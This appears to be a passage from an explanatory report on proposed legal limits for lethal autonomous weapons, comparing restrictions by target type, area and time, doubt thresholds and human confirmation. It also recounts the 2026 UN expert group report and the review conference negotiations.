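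This limit would have a real military disadvantage. Russia and Ukraine have both carried assault troops in civilian vehicles, and an army could do so more often to avoid attack by autonomous weapons. Civilians in similar vehicles might then be in greater danger from human operators. Without the limit, however, an autonomous weapon searching for the bakery truck could attack any family fleeing in the same model. The ICRC gives the example of a bus that carried troops but has returned to civilian use by the time the weapon strikes.

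The ICRC observes that objects that are military by nature are typically easier to recognise, but an army's ordinary cargo truck may be an exception. It is arguably military by nature, because the army bought it for military use, but it may look just like a commercial truck. A treaty would work better if it also required that the target profile not match common civilian objects.

### How much judgment does each limit remove?

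Some limits remove difficult questions from the weapon's task, while others only reduce the harm when it gets the answer wrong.

| Limit | Questions the weapon no longer has to answer | Questions that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Only objects that are military by nature | Whether a person is a fighter or has surrendered; what a civilian vehicle is being used for | Whether this is really a tank, and whether anything unusual protects it |
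| Small area and short duration | Few, unless someone has checked the area | What to do about anything unexpected that enters |
| Holding fire when in doubt | None | Whether there is any doubt |
| Human confirmation | Whether to attack this particular target | What to show the human |

Restricting weapons to attacking objects removes the most judgment, because it eliminates nearly every question about conduct and intent. It also leaves a task that developers can test with vehicles and radar signals. The main practical disadvantage is that the weapon cannot attack infantry, even where a commander is certain that everyone is an enemy soldier.

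Limits on area and time are most useful when they confine the weapon to places and times its user knows about. Suppose civilian vehicles come along a road at random, once every ten hours on average. A weapon active for 20 minutes has about a 3% chance of encountering one, compared with about 45% for a weapon active for six hours. But if enemy vehicles also arrive at random, the shorter period reduces encounters with them by the same factor, so the weapon will make fewer mistaken strikes, but they will be the same share of its total.

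A short operating time protects civilians more if someone has just watched the road and knows that only enemy vehicles are on it, because civilians then have little time to arrive. A rule that let the weapon operate for 20 minutes after the last human observation would therefore protect civilians better than one that allowed 20 minutes after launch, since the user might have launched it based on yesterday's pictures.

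Writing for Article 36, Brehm warns that clearing civilians from an area can gradually weaken their protection. People who stay may have to show they are not targets, although the law requires the attacker to establish that they are. Some will be too old or ill to leave, and others will not have heard the warning. Fences and warnings can make it less likely that civilians are present, but they do not change the civilian status of those who remain.

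A machine can follow an instruction to hold fire when in doubt more consistently than a frightened soldier can. However, the instruction doesn't prevent mistakes the machine makes with high confidence. The army must also decide how much doubt should rule out an attack, and commanders who are losing soldiers will want to lower the required confidence. This limit is a valuable addition to the others but cannot replace them.

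A person who must confirm a target can consider facts that the weapon's sensors cannot detect, provided that the person has time and another source of information. Otherwise the person may simply defer to the machine. It also matters what the weapon does when nobody responds. If a drone loses its link, it will hold fire if an operator must approve each strike, but it will attack if the operator only has ten seconds to cancel. An army could describe both arrangements as human control, although only the first leaves the decision to a person when the enemy jams the signal.

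Limits on target type, area and duration may be enough for a weapon that attacks warships or tanks where there are no civilians, without a person approving each strike. For attacks on people, those three limits leave most of the hard questions open. Of the four limits, only the requirement for confirmation would let a well-informed person try to answer them.

### The negotiations in 2026

The UN's expert group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The report lists elements that states could use in a future agreement, but does not decide whether that agreement would be binding. The elements cover human judgment and control, risk reduction, responsibility and a definition of lethal autonomous weapons. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL:Talk!, 2026), Sari calls the report a diplomatic breakthrough but finds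 parts of the definition unclear. The definition covers weapons and technological components "operating together", which could include a distant sensor that only might supply data for an attack.

According to the ICRC, the July draft of the report did not ban targeting people. It also omitted a provision from earlier drafts that restricted these weapons to objects that are military by nature. The ICRC still considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty, but wanted states to add both limits.

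Governments disagreed about what should follow the final report at a preparatory meeting in September, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria complained that the report had lost important paragraphs and that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute, but still wanted it to be the basis for negotiating a treaty. Russia welcomed the report but saw no convincing reason for new restrictions, and said each state should decide how to exercise human control. Britain and China supported further work under the convention without calling for a binding treaty.

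The review conference in November agreed to begin developing rules but left open whether they would be binding. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding agreement. *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on the ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog on 3 December, renewed the call for a specific ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

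Supporters of a treaty may not have to wait for consensus. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) points out that any party to the convention can propose a new protocol in writing, and that a negotiating conference must follow if a majority of the parties, at least 65, agree. In August the group described the experts' text as widely supported. Some parties might still hesitate to proceed without the main military powers, and a treaty adopted this way would not bind states that refused to join.
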